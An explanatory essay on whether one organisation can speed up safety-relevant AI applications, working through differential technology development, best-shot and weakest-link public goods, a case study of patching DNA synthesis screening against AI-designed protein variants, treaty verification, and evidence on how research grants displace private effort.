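# Whether one project, acting alone, can speed up the AI applications that make AI safer, and what it would have to build

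## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Some uses of artificial intelligence (AI) lower the risks that AI and other technologies create. A forecasting system can warn a government of a danger while there is still time to act, and another system can find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. A *safety-relevant application* is a use of AI meant to lower the risk of a large-scale catastrophe. Many such applications will probably appear eventually as AI improves. It is harder to say whether anyone can deliberately speed up their arrival, and whether one organisation can do it alone.

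In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) are fairly confident that one project can speed up AI applications that make AI safer. They mainly argue that some AI applications will be powerful tools against existential risks (dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects), and that people can bring these tools forward instead of waiting for them. In one line of their summary, they add that speeding up beneficial applications "can often be done unilaterally", meaning without the agreement of other developers, governments or rivals. Later they put it slightly more strongly, saying the methods "can generally be pursued unilaterally". They contrast this with delaying dangerous capabilities, which they say "may need consensus", so they hedge both claims. "Often" and "generally" allow for exceptions,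 and how far a project could get alone depends heavily on which applications those are.

### Where the idea comes from

The argument builds on an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named *differential technological development* in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. Bostrom thought that probably nobody can prevent a technology with large commercial potential from being developed, because some people will break any ban. That may be tolerable for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach that released self-replicating machines into nature could end humanity. He thought people can still influence how fast each technology develops and perhaps the order in which technologies arrive. He therefore proposed holding back dangerous technologies and bringing forward beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines,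 antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He added in a parenthesis that how much "we" can affect depends on how one defines "we", and the question here is how much a single organisation can affect.

Bostrom also counted superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth developing early, because it could help against other dangers. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt start from nearly the opposite view, that rapid AI progress is the greatest driver of existential risk in the world. The two positions conflict less if we consider uses of AI separately instead of treating AI as one technology, because some uses can be worth developing early while others are not.

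*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turns Bostrom's idea into advice for governments, philanthropic funders and companies. Its model case is climate policy, where advancing low-emission technologies early curbs a harm that older technologies cause. The paper recommends advancing defensive, safety and substitute technologies. A defensive technology, such as a vaccine, limits the harm without changing the risky technology. A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself. Co-author Anders Sandberg, in a book chapter of the same title, gives the example of carbon capture at a fossil-fuel power plant. A substitute does the same job as the risky technology with less danger. To show why the order of invention matters, Sandberg argues that humanity could have invented vaccines before long-range sea voyages, and that this would have prevented the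 huge epidemics that followed European ships to the Americas.

The policy requires somebody to foresee what a technology will do and somebody to be able to shift its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are only "sometimes viable". They also scaled back their proposal, from a "responsible innovation principle" in the original text of *Differential technology development* to a "consideration" in the revised version, to be used alongside others and not as a substitute for broader governance.

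In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, added a political element to the idea. He called his version d/acc, for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It means building technologies that favour defence over attack and do not hand more power to a central authority. The Center for AI Safety's *Defensive Accelerationism* contrasts this with giving governments control of AI so that they can protect everyone. A year later, in *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) addressed the criticism he had found most compelling, which was that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, building good things is too slow and somebody must also slow down the bad ones. He conceded that his first essay had offered no specific strategy for that. He now proposed legal liability for the people who use, deploy or develop AI and, if that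 proved too weak, a standing ability to cut the world's available computing power by roughly 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would run only if major international bodies signed off on them every week. A leading advocate of building defences had thus added measures that need states and that no builder can introduce alone.

### Applications rather than paradigms

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe their proposal as Bostrom's policy and defensive acceleration narrowed to AI. Their *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (Forethought, 2025) distinguishes speeding up from slowing down. It also distinguishes applications, the jobs people use AI for, from research paradigms, the general ways of building AI systems. For example, a system that works step by step through a language model and produces readable text belongs to a different paradigm from one trained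 end to end to act, and is easier to inspect.

| | Speeding up | Slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| **Applications** | Building a forecasting tool before the market would | Talking investors out of a harmful product |
| **Research paradigms** | Showing what a more transparent design can do, so that others take it up | Taxing or regulating a design that looks dangerous |

The argument occupies the top left quarter. Its authors chose speeding up because they think it is easier and more cooperative than slowing down. They would keep slowing down in the portfolio, but they judge it less promising and less neglected. They view safer paradigms more favorably. Discussing the paper on a podcast, Vaintrob said they left those aside because the topic is a little outside her field.

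Small organisations have a better reason to focus on applications. A change of paradigm can last, because later systems build on existing foundations, but the dominant paradigms tend to come from very well-funded developers, and pushing a rival design may speed up AI in general more than any one application would. The two rows also overlap, since an application of one generation sometimes becomes the foundation of the next.

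### Three clusters of applications

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt sort the promising applications into three clusters. Those in the first, which they call "epistemic", improve people's understanding, and the standard example is a forecasting tool. Good forecasts would help people prepare, and a tool with a strong enough track record could also bring the expectations of opposing parties closer.

The second cluster of applications helps groups coordinate. Groups that would all gain from an agreement often fail to reach one because they have little time, there are many parties, or each side has information it wants to keep private. Vaintrob sketches a negotiation tool that gives each party an AI delegate. Each party supplies its delegate with its preferences and with limits on what the delegate may disclose. The delegates consider far more proposals than human negotiators could, then propose a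 deal for people to accept or reject.

The third cluster covers applications that address specific risks. Its leading example is *automated safety research*, in which AI systems research how to make AI safe. If this work is automated early enough relative to the research that makes AI more capable, safety techniques might keep up. Vaintrob calls this her "cop-out cluster", and it does include whatever specialists on a given danger would like to speed up, from computer security to the detection of new pathogens.

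The grouping follows the sequence of seeing a problem, agreeing on what to do about it, and doing it. The authors don't insist on these categories, but they do insist on setting priorities. Vaintrob thinks AI for medicine or for tutoring children is probably quite beneficial, but she leaves both out because neither does much to prepare people for the dangers she expects soon.

### From a model to a tool in use

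The argument depends on a gap between what AI can do and what people use it for, and describing that gap requires a few technical terms. A *model*, the core of a present-day AI system, is a very large set of numbers that a developer adjusts by training on data until they turn an input, such as a question, into a useful output, such as an answer. Training and running a model both use *compute*, the processing power of specialised chips. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on examples of one kind of task. *Scaffolding* improves the software around a model (prompts, search, memory, tools, repeated attempts) without changing the model itself. An *agent* is a model combined with such software that lets it choose an action, carry it out, take in the result and choose the next action without a person approving each step. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring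 the answers. It is one form of *task evaluation*, which is any way to score how well a system does a task.

Vaintrob describes four stages: a model with underlying abilities, a system that performs some task well, an application people can download, and regular use. She believes the abilities often exist months before a usable application does, and that much of the delay is unnecessary.

She and Cotton-Barratt propose four ways to shorten it. First, a project can collect data on the task and write a task evaluation. A good evaluation lets a developer train a system against it automatically, much as AlphaGo improved by playing Go against itself, and gives companies a target to compete over. Second, a project can work on fine-tuning and scaffolding. Vaintrob recalled a late 2023 analysis by the research group Epoch, which estimated that such enhancements help as much as 5 to 30 times more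 training compute would. The next generation of models may erase this gain, but they think it can be worth having if it comes in a critical period or yields data that stay useful. Third, a project can try to persuade the company leaders and officials who allocate compute. Fourth, it can address obstacles outside AI, such as a clumsy interface, missing privacy protection or an unprepared institution. These obstruct *adoption*, the step from a working tool to its regular use by the people whose decisions matter.

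The list does not include learning algorithms or, in most cases, architectures (the internal designs of models), because improvements to them are usually too general to favour one application over another.

### Five premises

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt do not number their steps, but the case for a single project, meaning one organisation that decides on and pays for its own work, needs all five of these:

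1. Some AI applications lower the risk of catastrophe.
2. People can move the date at which such an application arrives.
3. A single project can move it without the agreement of others.
4. The gain comes at a time when it matters.
5. The side effects do not outweigh the gain.

An invented example shows how the premises connect. Suppose that a non-profit with six employees builds a tool to estimate when AI models will first give a novice real help in making a dangerous virus. The officials who oversee sellers of synthetic DNA consult it, see that the date is close and require the sellers to screen orders, which lowers the risk (premise 1). Existing models were good enough to build the tool with, but regulators are few and pay little, so no company had hurried to do it. The non-profit's tool is in use in January, whereas a company's would have been ready in September (premise 2). The non-profit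 rents access to a model, writes its own test questions and asks no rival or ministry for permission (premise 3). Screening is in force before the dangerous models appear in June (premise 4). The published questions and code help with forecasting and with little else (premise 5).

The eight months between January and September are the *counterfactual acceleration*, or how much earlier the tool is in use than it would have been without the project. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect that a key application could be sped up by a few weeks or months where the commercial rewards are obvious, and perhaps by many months or even years where they are not, but not by decades. *Displacement*, the loss of effect when a project only does what others would have done anyway, can reduce the acceleration.

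Short speed-ups can still count, they argue, because a small push might reverse the order in which a protective capability and the matching dangerous one arrive. They add in a footnote that order is not enough, since people also need time to build on the protective capability. Both points fit into one condition. Let $t_1$ be the date of the tool with the project, $t_0$ the date without it, $b$ the time that it takes to act on the tool's results, and $h$ the date of the hazard. The project turns a late response into a timely one only if

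$$t_1 + b < h < t_0 + b.$$

If the screening rule takes four months to bring in, that window runs from May to the following January. A hazard in March would come too early for the project to help, and by the spring of the next year screening would be in place either way. The window is as long as the speed-up, so if the hazard were equally likely to fall at any point in a 40-month span containing the whole window, eight months of acceleration would have a one-in-five chance of making the difference. This somewhat undercounts the benefit, because a better tool can be useful even when it doesn't change the order of events. Vaintrob points out that when AI improves quickly, getting the next version of a negotiating tool a month sooner could mean having a much more capable tool during that month.

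In discussing premise 5, the authors distinguish tools that are peripheral to AI progress, such as negotiation software, from tools that may contribute to it. Automating research in one field could help automate research in others, including the research that makes AI more powerful. Where this *spillover* shortens the time left to prepare for advanced AI, they would weigh that drawback against the benefit of having the tool early.

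The words "often" and "generally" apply to premise 3, which the four methods do not support equally. Anyone with some money and a few capable staff can build a dataset, an evaluation or scaffolding. To steer compute, however, a project must persuade someone who owns the chips, unless it is itself the company that owns them. Adoption also depends on other people. The non-profit in the example can finish its tool without anyone's permission, but the officials still have to be willing to consult it.

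## What one project can do without anyone's agreement

Premise 3 is a claim about work, though readers can easily mistake it for a claim about results. A project can act alone in three senses. It can build a tool without asking anyone, get it used without depending on an outsider's decision, and deliver the protection without other organisations doing their part. The non-profit in the invented example acted alone only in the first sense, because the protection also depended on willing officials and on every seller of synthetic DNA.

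### Why speeding up looks easier than delay

In the appendices that Forethought published with their paper, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that advancing a technology is easier than holding it back, because one breakthrough by anyone is enough to advance it, while holding it back requires stopping everyone. Where the potential profits are large, another developer can replace one who drops out. Delay also harms someone's interests, whereas nearly everyone can support a beneficial application, even people with different priorities. In the main paper, they add that builders can work in parallel, while people trying to influence politics compete to use a few means of influence.

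The core of this can be written in one line. If developer $i$ would finish a technology at date $t_i$, the world gets it at

$$T = \min(t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_n).$$

Suppose three developers would finish in months 10, 14 and 20. A new project that finishes in month 7 moves $T$ from 10 to 7 without needing anyone's consent. Someone who wants to delay the technology until month 24 must persuade all three developers, plus anyone who joins the race later. Persuading only the first moves $T$ to 14, and persuading the first two moves it to 20.

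The same line shows where the asymmetry weakens. Helping the slowest developer finish in month 12 instead of month 20 does not bring the technology forward, because it still arrives in month 10. The leader can also delay the technology by four months on its own, until the runner-up arrives, by stopping as some AI companies did for a while in 2026. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt were therefore right to say only that delay "may" need consensus. The rule also holds for harmful tools, which one overconfident developer can release against everyone else's judgement.

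The larger limitation is that $T$ is the date on which a technology exists, which can be before anyone uses it. A screening program protects nobody until someone runs it on real orders. The number of people who must adopt a technology varies greatly between applications.

### Best shot and weakest link

Economists have a way to describe that variation. A *public good* is a benefit that everyone in a group enjoys, whether or not they helped to pay for it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount available is the sum of what the members contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. If member $i$ contributes $x_i$ and the group ends up with $X$, then

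$$X = \max_i x_i \quad \text{(best shot)}, \qquad X = \min_i x_i \quad \text{(weakest link)}.$$

If three institutes each develop a vaccine against the same disease, and the vaccines score 2, 5 and 8 out of ten, everybody takes the one that scores 8. Protection works differently for three villages that share a river plain, where each is responsible for its own stretch of dike. If the dikes are 2, 5 and 8 metres high, a three-metre flood comes in over the lowest and floods all three villages. Hirshleifer's abstract describes the dike case as each member having a veto on the total.

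| Rule | Contributions of 2, 5 and 8 | The middle member goes from 5 to 9 | The lowest member goes from 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 19 | 17 |
| Best shot | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Weakest link | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The third column shows a single ambitious project. Under best shot, it sets the result for everyone, but under weakest link, its nine-metre dike adds no protection beyond that of the two-metre dike next to it.

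The rules also affect how people behave. In theory, free riding (enjoying the good while leaving the effort to others) should be greatest under best shot and least under weakest link. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly confirmed this in experiments where the subjects moved one after another. A best-shot tool can remain unbuilt for years, even though any one of a dozen organisations could build it, because each would rather leave the work to another. This is partly encouraging for a lone project, which cannot count on help but doesn't need any to build such a tool.

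### A forecasting tool for one ministry

A forecasting tool for a single ministry is close to a best-shot case. Suppose three teams offer a health ministry tools that forecast dangerous outbreaks, typically with two, three and six weeks' warning. The ministry can use the six-week tool and ignore the others. If a fourth team builds a tool that gives eight weeks' warning, the ministry gets that benefit whatever the other teams do, and whether or not any other ministry uses the tool.

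One project can realistically build such a tool alone, but Vaintrob worries about whether people will adopt such tools. One of her suggestions is to build for specific users or decision-makers who already want help, such as people trying to keep up with a fast-moving field. The project then needs only one willing customer to get its tool used, though how to win over that customer is a large subject of its own.

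The case is purely best shot only if two conditions hold. First, the ministry has to recognise which tool is best, and for rare events that takes a long track record. If it picks the three-week tool because of a better sales pitch, the eight-week tool adds nothing. Second, the ministry's response has to work within its own borders. With eight weeks' warning it can stock masks and prepare hospitals, but it cannot close another country's laboratory. Preparation at home is therefore close to best shot, but prevention abroad may depend on whichever government does least.

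### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories order custom DNA from specialised manufacturers. Most orders are for ordinary research and medicine, but a few could supply the material for a toxin or a virus, so many manufacturers run software that compares each order with known dangerous sequences and flags suspicious ones for review. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry that AI systems for designing proteins could produce harmful variants that this software would miss.

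According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used AI to generate thousands of variants of one toxin, then asked two large DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to test their screening on them. The variants passed. Microsoft had found the flaw with some outside help, but could not repair it because the software belonged to others. Horvitz and Wittmann brought in people from the firms that write screening programs, the two manufacturers, a university and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. They kept the work confidential until a repair existed.

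*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reported the results in *Science* in October 2025, two years after Horvitz first raised the question. The team had generated about 76,000 digital variants of 72 harmful proteins and run them through four screening programs. According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, the programs flagged nearly all the proteins in their original form. Thousands of the variants got through. Some programs performed far better than others, but eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that detection fell to zero in some cases for variants of one toxin.

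The software makers then wrote and deployed updates. The updated programs caught, on average, 97 percent of the variants that computer measures rated as more likely to work like the original protein, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, the study's preprint. In 2026 the team gave the updated programs a harder test, which Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues reported in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two of the four programs did well without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two improved on the earlier results. The researchers still want developers to find different screening methods urgently, before protein design improves further.

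It is hard to tell from the 97 percent figure how much harm the team prevented. The team made no proteins, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have been harmful. Clara Schoeder of the University of Leipzig made this objection in heise's *Study: Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised*, and added that making such proteins still takes considerable expertise. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, who took part in the study, also put the number of real attempts at misuse at "close to zero". As far as anyone knows, the team closed the gap before anyone had used it, which is good timing for a defence.

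The more important limitation for premise 3 is that the figure describes software, and an update only works at a manufacturer that runs it. Let $c$ be the share of manufacturers that screen and $d$ the share of dangerous orders that their software catches. If a dangerous order goes to a random manufacturer, the chance of stopping it is $c \times d$. Suppose an update raises $d$ from 50 to 97 percent. Where 80 percent of manufacturers screen, the chance of stopping the order rises from 40 to about 78 percent. Where only 20 percent screen, the same update raises it from 10 to about 19 percent. If the buyer knows which manufacturers don't screen, the chance is zero in both cases, and screening becomes a true weakest-link good.

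*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, published in June 2026 by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, makes the most detailed argument against that pessimistic reading. Its writers work at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, so they have a stake in the answer. They argue that a buyer who cannot tell which manufacturers screen takes a risk with every order, because a flagged order can lead to an investigation. They compare this with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let police trace stolen cars. Thieves couldn't see which cars had one, and theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2 percent of cars carried the device.

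The LoJack comparison explains the mechanism better than it predicts the size of the effect, because in the paper's own model of DNA screening, 2 percent coverage produces nothing like LoJack's effect. The model follows a would-be attacker through a series of steps, each with its own probability: giving up beforehand, choosing a manufacturer, getting caught, and trying again. Going from 10 to 20 percent coverage makes no meaningful difference, and the benefit grows quickly only above 50 or 60 percent. The paper's target is 80 percent, but this is not a threshold, since 75 percent would already be far better than 30.

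There are roughly 200 gene-synthesis companies in the world, so those percentages can be converted into numbers of companies to persuade. A small non-profit that persuaded 20 more companies to screen would have done remarkable work. But if only 20 had been screening before, this would change very little, because the target requires about 160.

Hirshleifer's theory that people free-ride least on weakest-link goods offers only limited reason for optimism here, because it assumes that contributors value the good enough to pay for their part. A DNA manufacturer pays for its own screening while the public gets the benefit, and investigators would struggle to trace misused material back to the manufacturer. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* lists cost as a major barrier to wider use. Software for checking sequences is already cheap or free, and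 checking customers is the larger expense. IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut that expense from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer. A single project can build such a tool and remove a good excuse for not screening, but the tool doesn't give an unwilling company a reason to start.

IFP therefore concludes that voluntary adoption will not be enough and that governments must require screening. As of June 2026, governments were still working on such requirements. A 2024 US framework had required researchers with federal grants to buy from companies that screen, but a presidential order in May 2025 called for the framework to be revised or replaced, and the new version had not appeared. A bill was before Congress, the EU had included screening in its proposed Biotech Act, and Britain and New Zealand were preparing rules.

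No single government can finish this job either. About 25 percent of gene-length DNA providers are in the United States, 11 percent in the EU and 33 percent in China. Even with full compliance, American and European mandates would cover 36 percent of providers, well below the level at which IFP's model begins to show large gains. Adding China brings the total to 69 percent. Voluntary screening elsewhere would add to this, and purchasing rules can have effects across borders. A German provider told IFP that it adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. Even so, the protection depends on several governments and well over a hundred companies. Microsoft and its partners improved one part of a system that others have to put in place. They may also have made the mandates easier to argue for, since legislators can ask more of an industry when working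 tools already exist.

### Verifying a treaty

Some agreements fail only because the parties can't trust each other to comply. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that AI could help, for instance as an arms inspector that both sides trust not to leak secrets. Vaintrob sketches how this might work between two rival states. State A wants to prove that it isn't using a large stock of AI chips for a purpose that both states have banned, without revealing where its data centre is or what the chips are doing. State B supplies an AI system that it trusts, perhaps one it built itself. A gives the system full information, and the system tells B only whether A is complying. A then confirms that the system has been reset and has forgotten the rest.

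State B must believe that state A gave the inspector true and complete information, and A must believe that the inspector has no hidden way to leak A's secrets. Suppose each side needs to be 90 percent confident before it will sign. If B reaches 95 percent and A only 40, there is no treaty, and making B more confident won't help, so the project has to raise A's confidence. This requirement is stricter than the one for DNA screening, which helps a great deal even at 80 percent coverage, because a two-party treaty achieves nothing if only one state is willing to sign.

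An independent group could still design such an inspector, publish the design and invite experts from both countries to attack it. That might save years if the two governments later wanted an agreement, so the claim about methods is right here. But the group would have sped up something that only the two governments can use. Vaintrob acknowledges that people have explored possible set-ups only "a bit" and that verification is probably a problem. Each government will also want to examine whatever it lets near its secrets, so the group will probably need both to take part before it can finish building the inspector.

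### Who owns the model

So far we have assumed that the builder has a capable model. A frontier company, meaning one that develops the most advanced models, already has one. It can fine-tune that model, assign its own chips to the job and put the finished tool into a product that millions of people already use. An outsider usually rents access to a model, so its freedom to build alone depends on the supplier.

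Price is the most ordinary part of that dependence. Scaffolding that runs a model 20 times on each question and keeps the best answer costs roughly 20 times as much as a single attempt, so a price rise that a bank would hardly notice can end a non-profit's project. The supplier also decides who gets the model and when. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its strongest public model, to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026, and said that paying ChatGPT users and developers would get access over the following days. Google also restricted initial access to its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September.

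A wait of a few days does little harm to most projects. Restrictions on what a model will do can be more serious, and they most affect people who study dangers. The public version of Astra refuses advanced requests about computer security. That may be a sensible way to keep attackers from using it, but an outsider building a tool to find and repair software flaws needs the blocked abilities and has to ask OpenAI for them. Suppliers can also cut off access entirely. After SpaceX, whose AI arm competes with OpenAI, bought the programming-tool maker Cursor, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. Cursor is a large commercial firm, and few safety projects would have more bargaining power.

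Outsiders can escape much of this by using open models, which anyone can download and run and which no supplier can take back. These are good enough for some jobs, and even Microsoft's team used open-source models to design its protein variants. But an outsider who wants to use that team's most sensitive data to improve DNA screening must apply to IBBIS, which decides who may see it, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). The restriction is reasonable, but it means that a project on the most dangerous subjects may need someone's consent before it writes any code.

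Owning the model removes most of these obstacles to building and some of the obstacles to use. It helps much less when protection depends on others. Even Microsoft, one of the largest companies in the world, had to approach the heads of two DNA manufacturers and the firms that wrote their software to get a discovered flaw repaired.

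## How much earlier a tool arrives because of the project

Premise 2 holds that people can move the date at which a protective application arrives. With $t_1$ and $t_0$ again standing for the dates on which a tool comes into use with and without the project, the counterfactual acceleration is

$$A = t_0 - t_1.$$

Anyone can look up $t_1$ afterwards. Nobody ever observes $t_0$, and the easiest way to overrate a project is to set it too late.

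Suppose a project builds a tool that sorts outbreak reports for health officials, who start using it in month 10. A company would have sold them a similar tool in month 18, so the project appears to have gained eight months. In month 14, however, an AI developer releases a new general model that does the same job when an official simply asks it to. The officials would have had the capability in month 14 anyway, so the gain is four months. More generally, if the company delivers in month $m$, the general model appears in month $g$, and people need $u$ months to put that model to this particular use, then

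$$t_0 = \min(m,\; g + u).$$

The four-month answer assumes that $u$ is zero, which is often too pessimistic because officials first have to notice that the model can do the job, get permission to use it and connect it to their reports. Vaintrob says that usable applications trail the underlying abilities by months, which implies that $u$ is large.

| Scenario | In use without the project | In use with the project | Gain |
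|---|---|---|---|
| No new general model | Month 18 | Month 10 | 8 months |
| General model in month 14, in use at once | Month 14 | Month 10 | 4 months |
| General model in month 14, in use three months later | Month 17 | Month 10 | 7 months |
| General model in month 14, in use at once, and the project finishes in month 16 | Month 14 | Month 14 | None |

In the last row, the project does competent work but doesn't change any dates. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt call the forces that shrink $A$ "futility dynamics" and respond to each one in Forethought's appendices.

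### Competing with companies

Founders and investors already search for profitable uses of AI, so companies may have taken the best openings before a project starts. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt largely accept this for the most lucrative applications and advise projects to choose ones that companies have little reason to build. But Vaintrob doubts that companies had taken very many openings by early 2025. She said on a podcast that AI companies made up 80 or 90 percent of the latest group at the startup programme Y Combinator. She also recalled hearing that such companies were growing from $1 million to $30 million about five times faster than others used to. She took this to mean that there were more opportunities than people pursuing them. That was probably true, but the same figures show founders rushing to fill the gaps, so they are little help in judging how long a gap stays open.

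Vaintrob's interviewer doubted that the few people who worry about existential risk could add much to computer security, a large industry in which AI companies can pay billions to protect themselves. Vaintrob answered that governments clearly invest too little in security, and that biotechnology companies invest less than she would like. She was unsure how far a project could speed up the tools. Her answer suggests looking for customers who need protection but won't pay much for it, because companies will be slowest to serve them. But no company is likely to take over such a tool when the project's grant runs out.

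A project can also drive a competitor away. Suppose the company in the example drops its plans when it hears that a non-profit will give the same tool away. If the non-profit succeeds, the officials still get the tool in month 10. If the non-profit collapses in month 10 and the company needs 14 months to start again, they get it in month 24, six months later than if the project had never existed. Leaving general models aside, a project that succeeds with probability $p$ has an expected gain, in months, of

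$$8p - 6(1-p) = 14p - 6.$$

At a 70 percent chance of success, the project brings the tool forward by an average of 3.8 months, compared with 5.6 if the company had carried on regardless. Below about a 43 percent chance, the project delays the tool on average. An organisation that announces a tool early to impress donors therefore puts other people's plans at risk as well as its own.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that companies may take a year or two to adjust, which is long enough for the gain to matter, and that a good demonstration can attract companies instead of driving them away. Vaintrob also mentions advance market commitments, in which a funder promises to pay whoever gets many people to use a tool, such as one for fact-checking. Economists have studied for decades whether outside money attracts private effort or replaces it, mostly in research funding.

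### What research grants displace

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, gives a reason for pessimism. Most research spending pays salaries, and the supply of scientists responds only weakly to pay, so when a government spends more, part of the money goes to higher pay for the same people. Using US wage data, he found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is closely tied to defence. He concluded that conventional estimates of how well such spending works may be 30 to 50 percent too high. If a budget rises by 10 percent and wages by 4 percent, for example, it buys only about 6 percent more research time. Firms without government funding also have to pay the higher wages, so they do less research.

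A non-profit with six employees is too small to raise the wages of AI engineers, although a programme that hired thousands might. It can still slow other work, because its six employees would otherwise have done something else. If two of them leave another safety project and it finishes three months late as a result, that delay counts against the benefit of the new tool.

The closest match to such a project is the US Department of Energy's Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) scheme, which gives research grants to small firms. Officials rank the applicants in each competition without knowing how many will win. *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) compared firms ranked just above the cutoff with firms just below it. These firms are nearly alike, so later differences between them are probably due to the grant. An early grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital, from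 10 to 19 percent according to an earlier version of the paper, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014). If 100 such firms win, about 19 will raise venture capital, but about 10 of those would have raised it without the grant. Counting all 19 as achievements of the programme would therefore make its effect look about twice as large as it was.

The size of the grant mattered less than who received it. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs* (Howell, 2019), which used data on more than 4,500 firms, found that the first grant, of up to $150,000, raised winners' employment by about 19 percent and their revenue by 15 percent. The follow-on grant, of up to $1 million, had no statistically significant effect on either. The first grant helped young firms most, and its effect on patents fell by 20 percent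 with each earlier award the firm had won. The size of the patent effect is less certain. The 2019 report puts it at about 250 percent, weighting each patent by how often later patents cite it, while the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, summarise the 2017 article as finding an increase of at least 30 percent.

Howell reviews her own findings in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, written for the National Bureau of Economic Research. On average, the early grants did not displace private capital, but awards to larger firms that win repeatedly do seem to. An older study of the same scheme, Wallsten (2000), compared 367 winners with 90 rejected applicants and found that the awards had displaced private research spending, according to slides on the National Academies website. Howell's comparison is more convincing because her winners and losers were so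 similar at the start, although it covers only two offices of one department.

These results apply fairly well to choosing who gets money for safety tools. They favour a new organisation with few other backers over an established one that has already won many grants. In Howell's work with the US Air Force, firms that won open competitions, where they could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need, were more likely to see the military adopt their technology. Winning a competition with a tightly specified topic had no measurable effect. A funder worried about outbreaks might therefore do better to describe the danger and let applicants propose the tool. The energy grants provide almost no evidence about overtaking, however, because energy firms do not face a new general-purpose technology every few months that can do their product's job.

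An open dataset or task evaluation differs from a grant to one firm because anyone can build on it. The nearest comparison is basic medical research. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) studied this research through grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH scores applications and funds them from the best score down until the money runs out. By luck, some research areas have more applications just above the cutoff than others, and so receive more money than expected. If eight applications from one area score close to the cutoff, four should win on average. If six win, the area receives about $3.2 million more than expected, since the average grant is $1.6 million.

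Using these windfalls, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that an extra $10 million led private firms to take out 2.7 more patents. The count includes patents on related subjects that do not cite any NIH-funded work, so it would not have risen if public money had merely replaced private research. The standard error is about 1.4, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to a little over five. A more precise calculation that does not rely on the windfalls gave 3.2. Half of the resulting patents concerned a different disease from the one the grant was for. These results support open datasets as a way to attract other people's effort, but a funder can't count on that effort going where it is most wanted.

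*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) reports the most encouraging result, that a 10 percent rise in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6 percent rise in privately funded research. This held across industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and among French firms. Private research also rose in the same industry in other countries. Governments may favour industries that are already growing, which would make their funding look effective even if it achieved nothing, so the study used predicted changes in defence research spending, which should depend less on an industry's prospects.

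This result applies least well to a single project. A defence ministry is a huge customer as well as a funder, so firms may spend their own money in the hope of winning contracts. A small non-profit cannot offer such contracts, but a government or a frontier AI company might. Even so, together with Howell's and Azoulay's results, this one suggests that complete displacement is unlikely.

All of this research measures amounts, such as wages, patents and spending, not how many months earlier anything came into use, so it can't supply a value for $A$. Energy technologies and medicines also take years to develop, and a company that needs two years to respond to a grant is slow by the standards of AI.

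### When a new general model arrives

A forecasting tool that beats every general model today may lose to the next one. Vaintrob's interviewer linked this worry to the "bitter lesson", the observation that AI has mostly advanced through general methods and more computing power rather than specialised designs. Vaintrob agreed that a project's effect probably fades over time, so a lot depends on how long the boost lasts.

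The analysis she recalled on the podcast was *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). Most of the enhancements they reviewed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

If developers quadrupled their training compute every year, they would match a fivefold gain in about 14 months and a twentyfold gain in about 26. These times are probably overestimates, because training methods also improve and a developer can build a popular enhancement into its next model. The review is also out of date, since it covers models from 2023 and earlier, and its estimates come from comparing published results, without new experiments.

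More recent tests can show whether the new model on its own beats the old model with its scaffolding, in which case the old tool is out of date. They can also show whether the same scaffolding still improves the new model. If it does, the project can stay ahead by switching its tool to the new model.

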